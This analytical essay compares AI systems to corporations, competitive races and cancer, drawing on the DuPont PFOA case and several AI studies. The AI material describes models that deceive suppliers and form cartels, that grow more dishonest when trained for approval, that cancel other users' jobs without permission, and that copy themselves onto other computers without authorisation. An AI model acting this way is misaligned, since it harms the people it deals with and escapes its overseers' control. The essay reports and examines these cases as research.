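Shapira and Zingales estimate what was at stake, converting all later sums into their value in 1984.

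| Item | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|
| DuPont's profits from using PFOA | About $1.1 billion |
| Cost of burning the waste | $18.8 million |
| Cost to the health of the plant's neighbours | At least $369 million |
| Legal penalties that DuPont eventually paid | About $100 million |

An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. The health estimate covers only the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts and only six diseases, including kidney and testicular cancer, that an independent panel of scientists later linked to PFOA. It leaves out environmental damage and the suffering of people who fell ill. Even so, it is almost twenty times the cost of the incinerator. Society would have been much better off if DuPont had kept making Teflon and burned the waste.

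DuPont's shareholders might not have been. The company pays, on this analysis, to go on polluting whenever

*B* > *π*(*L* + *R*),

where *B* is the money it saves by not burning the waste, *π* is the chance that somebody catches it, *L* is the legal penalty and *R* is the cost of a damaged reputation. Leaving *R* aside, $18.8 million is about 19% of $100 million. If the executives thought that the chance was below 19%, polluting was the better choice for shareholders.

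The penalties look small in the table because they came late. DuPont paid roughly $1.1 billion in all, including $670 million in 2017 to settle 3,500 lawsuits. Shapira and Zingales discount these payments at 9.8% a year, the interest rate on safe government debt in 1984. At that rate, a dollar due in 33 years is worth less than five cents, so the 2017 settlement adds only about $31 million to the total. The smaller 2005 settlements add about twice as much.

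Nobody knows how likely the executives thought penalties were. Shapira and Zingales argue for a low figure by listing four unlikely events that led to the penalties. A farming family whose cattle had died used a family connection to find a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. DuPont's managers had written candid emails without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The victims' lawyers spent settlement money on a health study of 65,000 people, paying each participant $400. If the events were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was 6.25%.

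This argument is weaker than the rest of the study. The lawsuits may have succeeded in an improbable way, but DuPont could have been caught in other ways, and *π* is the chance of getting caught in any of them. On the other hand, the 19% figure assumes that an incinerator would have spared DuPont every penalty. By 1984 the plant had been releasing PFOA for 33 years, so some lawsuits would probably have come anyway. That makes the incinerator worth less to shareholders and raises the break-even chance of getting caught above 19%.

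DuPont caused part of the delay by keeping quiet about PFOA, since its neighbours were unlikely to sue over a chemical they had never heard of. When its scientists asked in 1991 for money to study exposure to the chemical, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Recipients of a 1994 memo on PFOA's effects had to return their numbered copies for shredding. An in-house lawyer taught employees how to avoid leaving a paper trail, and also complained by email that the company would rather "save some money" than do what was right.

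Regulators were not much better informed. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont had helped to shape, presumed that chemicals already in use were safe and relied on companies to report any "substantial risk". When tests near the plant exceeded DuPont's own safety guideline of 1 part per billion, the company raised the guideline to 150 parts per billion. It also hired former officials of the federal environmental agency to deal with their old employer. Damage to reputations came too late to matter to the executives responsible in the 1980s. By the time the news broke, they had died or retired, or the press did not mention them.

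Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont because it was a respected company that seemed unlikely to behave like this. One case can't show how common such behaviour is, and this one doesn't prove that anyone calculated the profits of poisoning people. The documents contain no clear evidence that anyone consciously decided to do harm. A memo about the 1984 meeting left out key details and recorded a consensus that PFOA was not a hazard at low levels.

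The case is also difficult to use as evidence that companies maximise profit. In 1984 the bonuses of most board members depended on DuPont's earnings, and its executives held about 1.5 million stock options. A manager who cared only about pay before retirement would have made the same decision, even if it was going to ruin the shareholders in 2017. The study shows that polluting could have been best for shareholders, but it can't show that the executives did it for that reason.

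### From learning machines to companies, and back

*Learning from Learning Machines* (LaCroix and Bengio, 2020) sets out the analogy more explicitly than any work discussed so far. Travis LaCroix is a philosopher, and Yoshua Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. They accept that economics can inform AI safety, but they mainly use learning machines to draw conclusions about companies. The first two columns below condense their list of shared features.

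| Learning machines | Companies and other economic agents | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise a reward within limits | Optimise a reward, such as profit, within the law | Only roughly, for both |
| Ideally act for society's benefit | Ideally act for society's benefit | This is a wish, not a feature |
| Designers cannot foresee or specify everything | People drafting contracts cannot either | Yes |
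| Designers plan to revise the reward | The parties plan to renegotiate | Yes, if the agent cooperates |
| Later training fills gaps | A court or other third party fills gaps | In part: a court can explain its decision |
| The system may protect its current reward | The agent may act strategically | Possible for both, but not inevitable |

They infer from these features and the success of deep learning that broad principles, which people interpret case by case, will govern companies better than precise rules. Programmers never managed to write good rules for translation, and networks that learned from examples did far better. They argue that people also grasp morality intuitively and can't reduce it to a short list of rules.

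LaCroix and Bengio acknowledge that they list no differences between the source and target of their analogy, and one difference directly affects this conclusion. A translation system learns from millions of examples of good translations, whereas a regulator gets a handful of court cases. The DuPont affair is also a problem for them, because "substantial risk" is a broad principle and it gave the company an easy excuse for saying nothing. They would reply, reasonably, that outsiders should interpret the principle, but the result then depends heavily on what the outsiders know.

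LaCroix and Bengio also claim that an optimiser tends to end up at the edge of what its constraints allow, so profit-maximising companies will operate at the limit of the law. In linear programming, where the objective and the constraints are linear, there is always a best solution at a corner of the permitted region. LaCroix and Bengio concede that this fails for some other problems, but argue that companies must be at the edge because they lobby to relax the law. However, a company can have reason to lobby without being at the edge. For example, a company might make a legal drug well within every limit but stand to earn more from a drug that the law bans. DuPont fits the claim badly for a different reason. In 2005 it paid $16.5 million to settle a federal case over its failure to disclose information. When a penalty is small or unlikely enough, a profit-maximiser treats it as a business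 expense and will sometimes break the law.

### Contracts with gaps

To get from economics to AI, LaCroix and Bengio rely on *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), which compares an AI's reward function with a contract. Economists call the person who wants something done the principal and the one who does it the agent. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation, so that the agent always did best by serving the principal. Nobody can write one, because there are too many situations to list, some are impossible to verify, and drafting costs money. AI designers face the same obstacles, so they also leave gaps. The land example in the previous section showed what an optimiser can do when its objective has a gap.

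Human contracts work fairly well despite their gaps. A removal company may pay its staff by the box and say nothing about vases, yet most workers will walk round a vase in their path. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to institutions such as law and culture, which supply a contract's unwritten terms. They propose building AI that can fill gaps in the same way, by considering what a community would think is wrong.

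This comparison is stronger than the one about profit because it requires only an incomplete objective and an agent that acts on it. It holds whether a company maximises profit, revenue or its chief executive's bonus. An important difference is that employees already have their own interests when they are hired, and the contract is meant to align these with the employer's, whereas an AI's aims, so far as it has any, come from its training. A financial penalty would therefore influence an AI only if training had made it care about money.

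*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) agrees that complete contracts are impossible for AI systems, but says that researchers have done little to explore the implications for language models. Part of the problem is easier with these models because they pick up many of the unwritten terms from the enormous amounts of human writing they learn from, so nobody has to list them. But a model could know that vases matter without having any reason to care, whereas the removal worker has a reason, whether that is decency or the fear of losing the job.

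### What carries over to AI

AI training also relies on a proxy, but nobody wants an AI's reward score for its own sake, whereas DuPont's shareholders wanted the profit. This difference should help, because a developer whose model earns a high score by doing bad work has a useless product and a reason to fix it. The developer loses that reason when the work is good and the harm falls on somebody else. For example, a pricing system that keeps its owner's customers happy while cheating suppliers leaves its developer in much the same position as DuPont with its incinerator, unless the suppliers can find out and complain.

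The most useful lesson from companies may be that an agent can know about a harm and have no motive to avoid it. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) describes both corporations and future superintelligences as optimisers that know people have complex values, though it warns against pushing the comparison too far. DuPont's staff knew enough about birth defects to move women out of the PFOA unit, but the company still left the neighbours drinking the contaminated water. The vending-machine models that invented quotes from suppliers could presumably have explained why lying is wrong. Asking a model whether an action is harmful is therefore a poor test of what it will do when avoiding the harm conflicts with its goal.

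A developer can at least try to train that motive into a model. Kuipers hopes companies can instead find ways to draw on the moral sense of their employees. DuPont had such people in its medical department, which wanted to stop using PFOA in 1984, but the heads of the business units made the decision.

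## Growth that nobody chose: markets, bureaucracies and competition

DuPont's executives met in May 1984 and decided to go on polluting, so what they knew and wanted helps explain why the tap water contained PFOA. A lot of harmful growth happens without anyone making such a decision. Fishing crews can empty a sea even though every skipper wishes the others would stop. To explain a case like that, we have to look at the situation people are in, because their wishes alone would lead us to expect a better outcome.

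### Moloch

The AI debate's name for this problem, Moloch, comes from *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, where Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for whatever makes modern life so cruel. He uses it for competition that makes everyone sacrifice what they value, though none of them wants to. He argues that nobody keeps this system going, even though everyone hates it. He doesn't believe there is a demon, but he thinks picturing the system as a person makes it easier to notice that it isn't one.

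The essay's clearest example is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each of which would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the waste wipes out all profits. If every farm installs a filter that costs $300 a month, each earns $700. But a farmer who disconnects the filter saves $300 and loses only $1, and so earns $999 while the others drop to $699. Other farmers then do the same. Once more than 300 filters are off, even the farms without filters earn less than the $700 they all had before, yet each of them would lose another $299 by reconnecting. A voluntary pact has the same weakness because the first farmer to break it gains $299 a month.

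According to a summary of *Meditations On Moloch*, Alexander's general rule is that once one competitor gains an edge by sacrificing a shared value, the others must sacrifice it too or be replaced. Afterwards, their relative positions are about the same as before, but they have all lost the shared value.

Alexander names four restraints that have kept competition from ruining everything. There may be enough spare resources that nobody has to compete for all they need. Bodies have limits, so even a slave-owner has to let people eat and sleep. Companies and politicians have to please customers and voters, who have human values. And people can coordinate, usually through governments. Alexander expects technology to erode the first three, and thinks that a country which coordinates well can still lose to foreign rivals that don't. He therefore ends the essay by hoping for a "Gardener", a superintelligence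 that shares human values and is powerful enough to stop destructive competition among everyone else.

This last step is the weakest. There are many options between a pact among fish farmers and an AI that rules the world, and an AI that could stop every competitor would also be very hard to stop if its values were slightly wrong. The earlier steps don't depend on this one, though.

### A race between two laboratories

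Suppose two AI laboratories, A and B, compete for a market worth $100 million. If both test their products thoroughly, or both skip the tests, they launch together and get $50 million each. If only one skips the tests, it launches first and gets $80 million. Skipping the tests also causes accidents, which cost the laboratory responsible $20 million on average. The table shows profits in millions of dollars.

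| | B tests | B skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 60 |
| **A skips the tests** | A 60, B 20 | A 30, B 30 |

Laboratory A makes $10 million more by skipping the tests, whatever laboratory B does. The same is true for B, so both skip them and make $30 million each, when each could have made $50 million if both had tested. Both have counted the full cost of their accidents, and neither is reckless or badly informed. They would gladly sign an agreement to test if they could trust each other to keep it.

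A fine of more than $10 million for skipping would end this race, and repetition might too. Suppose the laboratories compete every year, and each will test until the other skips and then never test again. Skipping now gains $10 million this year but loses $20 million in every later year, so it is worthwhile only if a laboratory values next year's money at less than a third of this year's. Repetition can prevent skipping only if each laboratory can see whether the other has tested and both expect more rounds. A laboratory won't expect more rounds if it thinks the first company to build some very powerful system will win permanently.

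Outsiders can benefit when rivals fail to cooperate. When GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its own minimum price in the vending-machine contest, it was dishonest towards its rivals, but the lower price was good for customers. Moloch is a useful name for races that sacrifice something worth keeping, but high prices are worth keeping only for the seller.

### A small advantage over a long time

The two laboratories understand their situation and respond to it, but selection can work without anyone doing either. In a hypothetical industry, firms that cut corners grow by 7% a year and careful firms grow by 5%. The corner-cutters begin with 10% of the industry, so they are one-ninth as large as the careful firms. Each year that ratio rises by a factor of about 1.019 (1.07/1.05). After 100 years it has risen 6.6-fold, and the corner-cutters have about 42% of the industry. After 200 years they have about 83%.

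In this example, the industry becomes much more careless over a century, even though no firm changes its behaviour or drives another out of business. The careful firms also grow, to over 130 times their original size.

The arithmetic assumes that firms never change type or imitate each other and that nobody regulates them, which is very unrealistic over two centuries. If careful managers copied the faster-growing firms, the change would take far less time, though after a bad scandal managers might copy the careful firms instead. A rule that reduced corner-cutters' growth by two percentage points would stop the change completely. A small, steady advantage is enough to produce the change if nothing interferes for long enough, but real industries rarely go undisturbed for that long.

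Time matters less if the process is quicker. If the same growth rates applied per week instead of per year, the firms that cut corners would hold more than half the industry after 117 weeks.

### Systems that leave things out

Competition is only one way that a system can do harm nobody intended. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi described another in *The Economist* in June 2023, and Farrell published a longer version, *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023), soon afterwards. Shoggoths are shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction that rebel against their makers. People worried about AI had adopted one as a picture of a language model, with a friendly mask hiding the tentacles. Farrell replies that we have been living among shoggoths for a couple of centuries, and he counts the market, the bureaucracy and even democracy among them.

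Markets and bureaucracies each condense more knowledge than any one person could hold. A company that makes car batteries doesn't need to know how lithium is mined, because the price contains the information it needs. The economist Friedrich Hayek admired markets for this. Government offices sort people into categories so that officials can tax or help millions of strangers, and the social scientist James Scott wrote about how much local knowledge is lost in the process. A form with boxes for "employed" and "unemployed", for example, has no place for someone who works one week in three. In Farrell's view, language models similarly condense the huge amount of text that people have written.

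Alexander's fish farmers do harm because they are rivals, and a single owner of the whole lake would keep the filters on. A benefits office has no rivals, yet its form still fails the irregular worker, so ending competition would not solve the problem Farrell describes. Farrell thinks modern life would be impossible without markets and bureaucracies, and would rather study how they will combine with AI than try to escape them. A model might deal with the irregular worker better than the form does. But someone appealing a clerk's decision can follow the paperwork, and it is far harder to trace a model's decision back through its training.

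The account is thinner on growth itself. Farrell quotes Shalizi's 2012 remark that these systems have "an implacable drive" to expand, but the essay explains this only in part, by noting that impersonal rules work at a scale where personal ties do not. The historian C. Northcote Parkinson suggested another mechanism in 1955. He argued that officials with too much work prefer two subordinates to one equal, who might become a rival, and that the subordinates then make work for each other. An organisation can therefore grow without anyone wanting it to. Parkinson's example was the British Admiralty, whose office staff grew by 78% between 1914 and 1928 while the number of the navy's largest ships fell by two-thirds.

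### Would selection make AI systems selfish?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety applies evolutionary reasoning to AI systems themselves. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, because they differ from one another, developers build new ones out of old ones, and customers adopt some much more widely than others.

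Hendrycks then argues that the variants that spread fastest will tend to be selfish, in the sense that they spread their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend anything. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law and a competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has and a few more, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, if a company can easily switch off one system but has built its whole operation around another, it will keep the second when it wants to cut costs. Because developers can replace AI systems much faster than animals breed, Hendrycks expects such effects to build up quickly.

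Hendrycks argues that selection can act on firms and AI systems even though neither has offspring, because the resemblance it needs between one version and the next can come about in any way. When Microsoft gave up on its browser Internet Explorer, it built the replacement on the same technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread into a rival's product. The firms in the growth example get bigger without having offspring.

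The objection fails as a point of principle, but a more modest version has some force. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that companies constantly borrow from their rivals and sometimes redesign a product from scratch, which tangles the lines of descent along which small advantages would have to accumulate.

Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that developers decide which AI systems to release and which to drop, whereas the evidence that selection produces selfishness comes mostly from wild animals. Dogs vary, inherit traits and leave different numbers of puppies, so they meet all of Lewontin's conditions, yet breeders have made many of them meek and obedient. A dog that bites people usually doesn't get to breed. Boudry and Friederich don't conclude that bred systems are safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight. They agree with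 Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they copied themselves and competed without human control.

Three scientists, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, have since argued in *Evolvable AI* that this case is getting closer. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where people do neither. The comparison with domestic animals doesn't reassure them, because farmers select for things like the taste of milk, which doesn't affect how easily they can control a cow, while developers select AI systems for intelligence, which could make them harder to control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that chess programs have far overtaken the best human players without getting any harder to control. This is true, but a chess program can only choose chess moves, so it is a poor guide to an agent that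 can, for example, spend money from a bank account.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and that a limited number of tests can easily miss a rare catastrophic failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but an ecosystem scenario would need it.

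Boudry and Friederich seem right that competition between companies doesn't by itself give AI systems an animal's instinct to survive. But much of Hendrycks's worry doesn't depend on that instinct. A shop that chooses the most profitable pricing agent, much as a breeder selects animals for desired traits, may not care whether the agent cheats a supplier. Boudry fairly blames the people doing the selecting rather than blind evolution, but accepts that such selection can still harm society, as when tobacco companies made cigarettes more addictive.

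### Training models on what wins

El and Zou (2025) ran a small version of this kind of selection in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social-media posts about real news. Each model wrote two drafts, and an audience of 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning drafts. In a second version, which the table covers, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked new messages for falsehoods.

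| Model and task | How often it beat its untrained self | False or misleading messages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The models had instructions to stay truthful, but one trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

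The study's results are more mixed than its title suggests. Llama's social-media posts became both more popular and more accurate. With the simpler training, Qwen's sales pitches did no better than before (50.1%), but the share that misled customers rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. It is also odd to call this a race, because both drafts came from the same model, and a monopolist that trained a model on its customers' preferences would be doing the same thing. The experiment supports the idea that selecting for approval can select for dishonesty, often but not always, though it used small models whose rates of falsehood mostly stayed low.

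### Teams in which nobody takes charge

If Alexander's account fitted groups of AI agents, we would expect them to do badly mainly because each agent took too much. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving all users with a team in which each user had a separate agent, using 77 scenarios where several users' requests competed for something scarce.

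In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single agent running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message one another and 7% when they couldn't. Greed explains little of the shortfall. In the larger teams, most agents did nothing. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. Teams also spent the budget on jobs that never finished. Some GPT and Qwen agents behaved ruthlessly, cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without permission several times a night, but the runs in which this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario.

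Simple procedures often helped. In a simulated clinic, Opus 5 teams got urgent patients seen on time, and rebooked the patients they displaced, in 70.5% of cases. This rose to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%, when the instructions forbade offering patients anything other than a same-day visit and told agents to act on what they heard and to book before ending the call. In another setting, agents placed group orders before reading each other's messages. Blocking the order until they had read them fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% from rerunning the task unchanged.

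The users in these scenarios wanted different things, but Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) removed that source of conflict in *Aligning AI Teams*. They asked either one agent or a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each would cost $108,000, more than the $100,000 allowed. The agent or team therefore had to choose between saving lives and staying within the budget.

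With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's software detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. But greater capability didn't always make teams worse. On the task of recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

Most of the programmers' failure followed a pattern familiar from offices, in which people finish their own part and leave the safety of the whole to somebody else. Srinivasan and colleagues recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. These three facts statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents in the programming task, but much less in the news task. Neither peer review among the agents nor a group chat reliably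 helped. The most reliable remedy was to give one agent authority over safety and have the manager write down what safety required.

The agents were all on the same side, and they faced no race or selection. Ending competition between AI companies would not prevent this failure, which is closer to a badly run bureaucracy than to Moloch.

### How races stop

Real people care about one another at least a little, and they make laws. According to *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, Alexander is too pessimistic because his argument seems to assume that people are 100% selfish, and things would look much better if they were only 95% selfish. We can check this with the two laboratories. A laboratory that skips the tests gains $10 million and costs its rival $30 million. If it values each dollar of its rival's at five cents of its own, it counts that loss as only $1.5 million, so it still skips. But suppose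 that skipping also does $200 million of expected harm to the public, which the laboratory discounts at the same rate. It now counts the total harm as $11.5 million, more than its gain, so it tests. A little concern for others can stop a race when the harm is large and the racers know about it.

Customers can also reward caution. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aviation, which has become much safer despite fierce competition between airlines. Regulators and passengers both demanded safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious lapses in the airline's security, and the legal settlements helped to bankrupt it. Chemical companies don't face the same pressure from customers, because the people most at risk, such as DuPont's neighbours, are not the ones buying their products, whereas the people most likely to die in a plane crash have bought tickets. Boudry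 and Friederich concede that AI will be harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and engineers understand much less about how it works.

Governments have occasionally stopped a race. By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were working on defences against nuclear missiles, and each side's defences gave the other a reason to build more missiles to get through them. In 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two defended sites. They cut the limit to one in 1974, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

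The treaty had only two parties, which expected to face each other for decades and could check each other's compliance. Missile defences need huge radars that satellites can photograph, and the treaty barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring. AI developers are more numerous, and satellites cannot reveal whether one of them has skipped a safety test, so an agreement between them would need inspectors inside the laboratories.

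## Growth that harms its host: the cancer comparison

Competing firms can ruin something they all depend on, as the fish farmers did with their lake. A tumour does the same to the body it lives in, and opponents of economic growth have compared it to cancer for decades. The American writer Edward Abbey wrote the best-known version: "Growth for the sake of growth is the ideology of the cancer cell." O'Toole (2024), in *Quote Origin*, traces the line to a 1969 issue of *LOOK* magazine, where Abbey complained about estate agents and engineers who wanted to turn the desert into another Los Angeles.

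Abbey returned to the idea in 1988, in a passage quoted on WIST, adding that cancer's only purpose is growth but that it also results in the death of the host. EconoSpeak (2019) points out that cancer cells don't have ideologies, which if anything makes the line more apt, because growth can continue without anyone believing in it. But the growth of Phoenix did have a purpose beyond itself. People moved there because they wanted somewhere to live, and anyone who calls the city a tumour has to explain why that purpose doesn't count.

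### "Algorithmic cancer"

Connor Leahy, founder of the AI company Conjecture, has applied the comparison to AI. He discussed it with the podcaster Nate Hagens on The Great Simplification, in a conversation recorded in May 2025, according to Resilience's *Algorithmic Cancer* (2025). Hagens is the first to say "algorithmic cancer" in the conversation, but he credits Leahy with coining the phrase. Hagens uses it to mean an addiction to AI that spreads around the world until some people lose their sense of who they are.

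Leahy's own explanation starts with engineering. People who don't understand aeroplanes build ones that crash, and ordinary software tends to break down once it is too complicated for anyone to understand. Leahy calls this "software senescence", after the state in which ageing cells stop dividing. AI developers can get past this limit by adding data and computing power, which makes a system more capable even if they don't know how it works inside. The terms "senescence" and "cancer" fit the biology well, since senescence is one way the body stops damaged cells from multiplying, and cancer cells have escaped it.

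He then gives a different kind of example. When an update made ChatGPT agree with almost anything its users said, Leahy received about ten times as many emails from people with delusions, who attached screenshots of the chatbot telling them they were right. He says Silicon Valley sees such users as excellent engagement figures, and he calls this algorithmic cancer. He also calls it pollution, because it harms society and the companies don't pay for the harm. The episode's web page, The Great Simplification's *Algorithmic Cancer*, defines the term differently, as AI-generated content that crowds out human work because algorithms can't tell them apart.

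These are separate problems, and some are more like cancer than others. Pollution is an externality, and a company can pollute for years without growing. Growth that nobody understands isn't unique to cancer, since a healthy baby also grows without its parents understanding the cell biology. The web page's definition is the closest to cancer, because tumour cells compete with healthy cells for space and food, and survive partly because the immune system fails to recognise them.

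### Cheating in a cooperative body

A human body contains tens of trillions of cells, and nearly all of them will die with it. They cooperate so that a few sperm or egg cells can pass on the genes they share. *Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) treats cancer as cheating on this arrangement, meaning that a cell breaks shared rules in a way that helps it survive or multiply. Cheating in this sense doesn't require the cell to have a strategy.

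Cancer develops through selection among cells. Cells make mistakes when they copy their DNA, and occasionally a mistake makes a cell divide slightly more often or fail to respond to a signal to die. Its descendants inherit the mistake and begin to outnumber their neighbours. As their numbers grow, so does the chance that one will acquire a second mistake that helps it multiply, and the process repeats until some of them can invade other tissue.

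Selection among whole animals works against this, because an animal that dies of cancer when young leaves no offspring. Animals have therefore evolved overlapping defences, though Aktipis (2015), in *Principles of cooperation across systems*, notes that these need only work well enough and long enough for the body to reproduce. She also argues that suppressing cheating becomes harder and takes more resources as a cooperative system gets larger. Yet whales and elephants get less cancer than expected for their number of cells, and elephants carry about twenty copies of an important tumour-suppressing gene of which people have one. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to danger, but elephants acquired their defences over millions of years in which less well-protected animals died, and AI developers can't develop defences that way.

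Aktipis and colleagues list five forms of cooperation that break down in cancer, and they carry over to economies and AI systems unevenly.

Most cells in an adult rarely divide, and cancer cells ignore the signals that hold them back. An economy has no comparable rule against growth, so a firm does nothing wrong simply by doubling its sales. AI is closer to the body in this respect, because a model normally runs only where somebody has decided to run it. It would break a rule if it copied itself to other computers without permission, as in the experiments that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry cite, but not if its owner ran ten times as many copies to meet demand.

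*Controlled death.* Damaged or unneeded cells destroy themselves, but tumour cells tend not to. Bankruptcy removes failing firms in a somewhat similar way, though a government can prevent this, as when it rescues a bank. But creditors and courts impose bankruptcy from outside, whereas a cell has its own mechanism for dying. AI models are like firms in this respect, because developers retire them and they don't delete themselves when they malfunction.

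*Division of labour.* Tumour cells lose the specialised form of the tissue they came from, and doctors grade tumours partly by how much of it remains. Aktipis and colleagues report this loss in every form of multicellular life, and suspect that cancer researchers have given it too little attention. The loss has no good counterpart in corporations or AI. A firm that stops doing anything useful usually loses its customers, and developers make AI models general on purpose. The team of agents that wrote the sepsis software had the opposite problem and failed because its members kept too strictly to their own jobs.

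Tumours release signals that make blood vessels grow towards them, and they give nothing in return for the blood. A data centre also draws on a shared supply when it uses electricity from the grid, but it pays for that electricity. The comparison is closer if other people pay, for instance if households' bills cover the cost of new power lines for the data centre. It is closest for the paperclip maximiser, which takes whatever it can use.

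Healthy cells maintain the mesh of proteins around them, while cancer cells dissolve it, which helps them invade. DuPont also damaged its surroundings, but PFOA in the tap water didn't help the company sell Teflon. AI-generated text might be a closer match. If it made human writing so hard to find that people had to rely on AI to find it, the damage would help AI spread. This is a guess, but researchers could test it.

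Economies also have a defence against cheats that bodies mostly lack. Aktipis built simulations in which some agents always cooperated but left any partner that cheated them, and this strategy did better than every other she included. Customers and employees can leave a company in the same way, but a liver cannot move away from a tumour. Cheats did better only when they could easily find new partners, which is worrying for software that can reach millions of strangers.

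Cancer cells can also cooperate. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* (Capp, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) describes a breast cancer that needed two types of cell to grow fully, because one type relied on a protein that the other released. In other cancers, invasive cells clear a path through the tissue and less mobile ones follow. Capp and colleagues suggest that cancer cells may cooperate by reusing abilities that healthy cells already have. A language model might not have to invent harmful behaviour either. Its training text includes a great deal about price-fixing and lying, so the models that formed cartels in the vending-machine tests had plenty of human examples to draw on.

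### Cells whose goals shrink

The biologist Michael Levin describes cancer in terms of goals. A cell's goal, in his sense, is a state it works to restore, so a cell can have goals without thinking about them. Healthy cells exchange electrical and chemical signals, and together they pursue goals that none could pursue alone, such as a liver of the right shape. In *Cancermorphic Computing Toward Multilevel Machine Intelligence*, Moreddu and Levin (2025) argue that a cancer cell drops out of this network. The scale of the goals it can pursue, which they call its "cognitive light cone", shrinks to that of its single-celled ancestors. It then treats the rest of the body as part of the outside world.

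On this account, the cancer cell is almost the reverse of the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom's machine is dangerous because its goal covers the whole universe, whereas the danger of Levin's cell comes from a goal that extends no further than the cell itself. The cell is more like the manager who put off maintenance to earn a bonus and had stopped considering anything beyond one division's profit for one year.

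Moreddu and Levin say that computers can't currently suffer anything like cancer because their parts are passive and have no agendas of their own. Teams of AI agents look like an exception, since each agent can pursue its own goal. In the experiment with the shared computing budget, some agents cancelled other users' jobs, but each had worked for a single user from the start, so its goal had not narrowed. A true counterpart to cancer would be an agent that first served the whole team and later protected only its own share of the work.

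Moreddu and Levin, however, present tumours as something for engineers to imitate rather than as a warning. If the central server of a sensor network failed, the surviving sensors could form small networks, much as cancer cells found new colonies. A device short of power could draw on its neighbours, much as a tumour recruits blood vessels. Moreddu and Levin admit that such systems might multiply tasks out of control or drain the devices around them, and for self-modifying programs they propose checkpoints that erase harmful changes. The system is only a proposal, but if built, it could go wrong in the way that bodies do.

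### Tumours slow down

Abbey's remark calls to mind a tumour that keeps doubling until it kills the patient, and researchers once expected tumours to grow in a similar way. *Dynamics of Tumour Growth* (Laird, 1965) reports that various tumours in mice, rats and rabbits instead followed a Gompertz curve, which resembles exponential growth at first, though the growth slows steadily from the beginning.

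Suppose a tumour has a starting size of 1 and a ceiling of 1,000, and that its growth rate shrinks at a continuous rate of 10% a month, which halves it about every seven months. Its size after *t* months is

1,000 × (1/1,000)^*k*, where *k* = e^(−0.1*t*).

At the start it grows fast enough to double in about a month. The last column shows what would happen if it kept growing at that rate.

| Months | Gompertz curve | Steady exponential growth |
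|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 23 | 63 |
| 12 | 125 | About 4,000 |
| 24 | 534 | About 16 million |
| 36 | 828 | About 63 billion |

The tumour takes about four months to double from 125 to 250, and another seven to reach 500. It never quite reaches 1,000.

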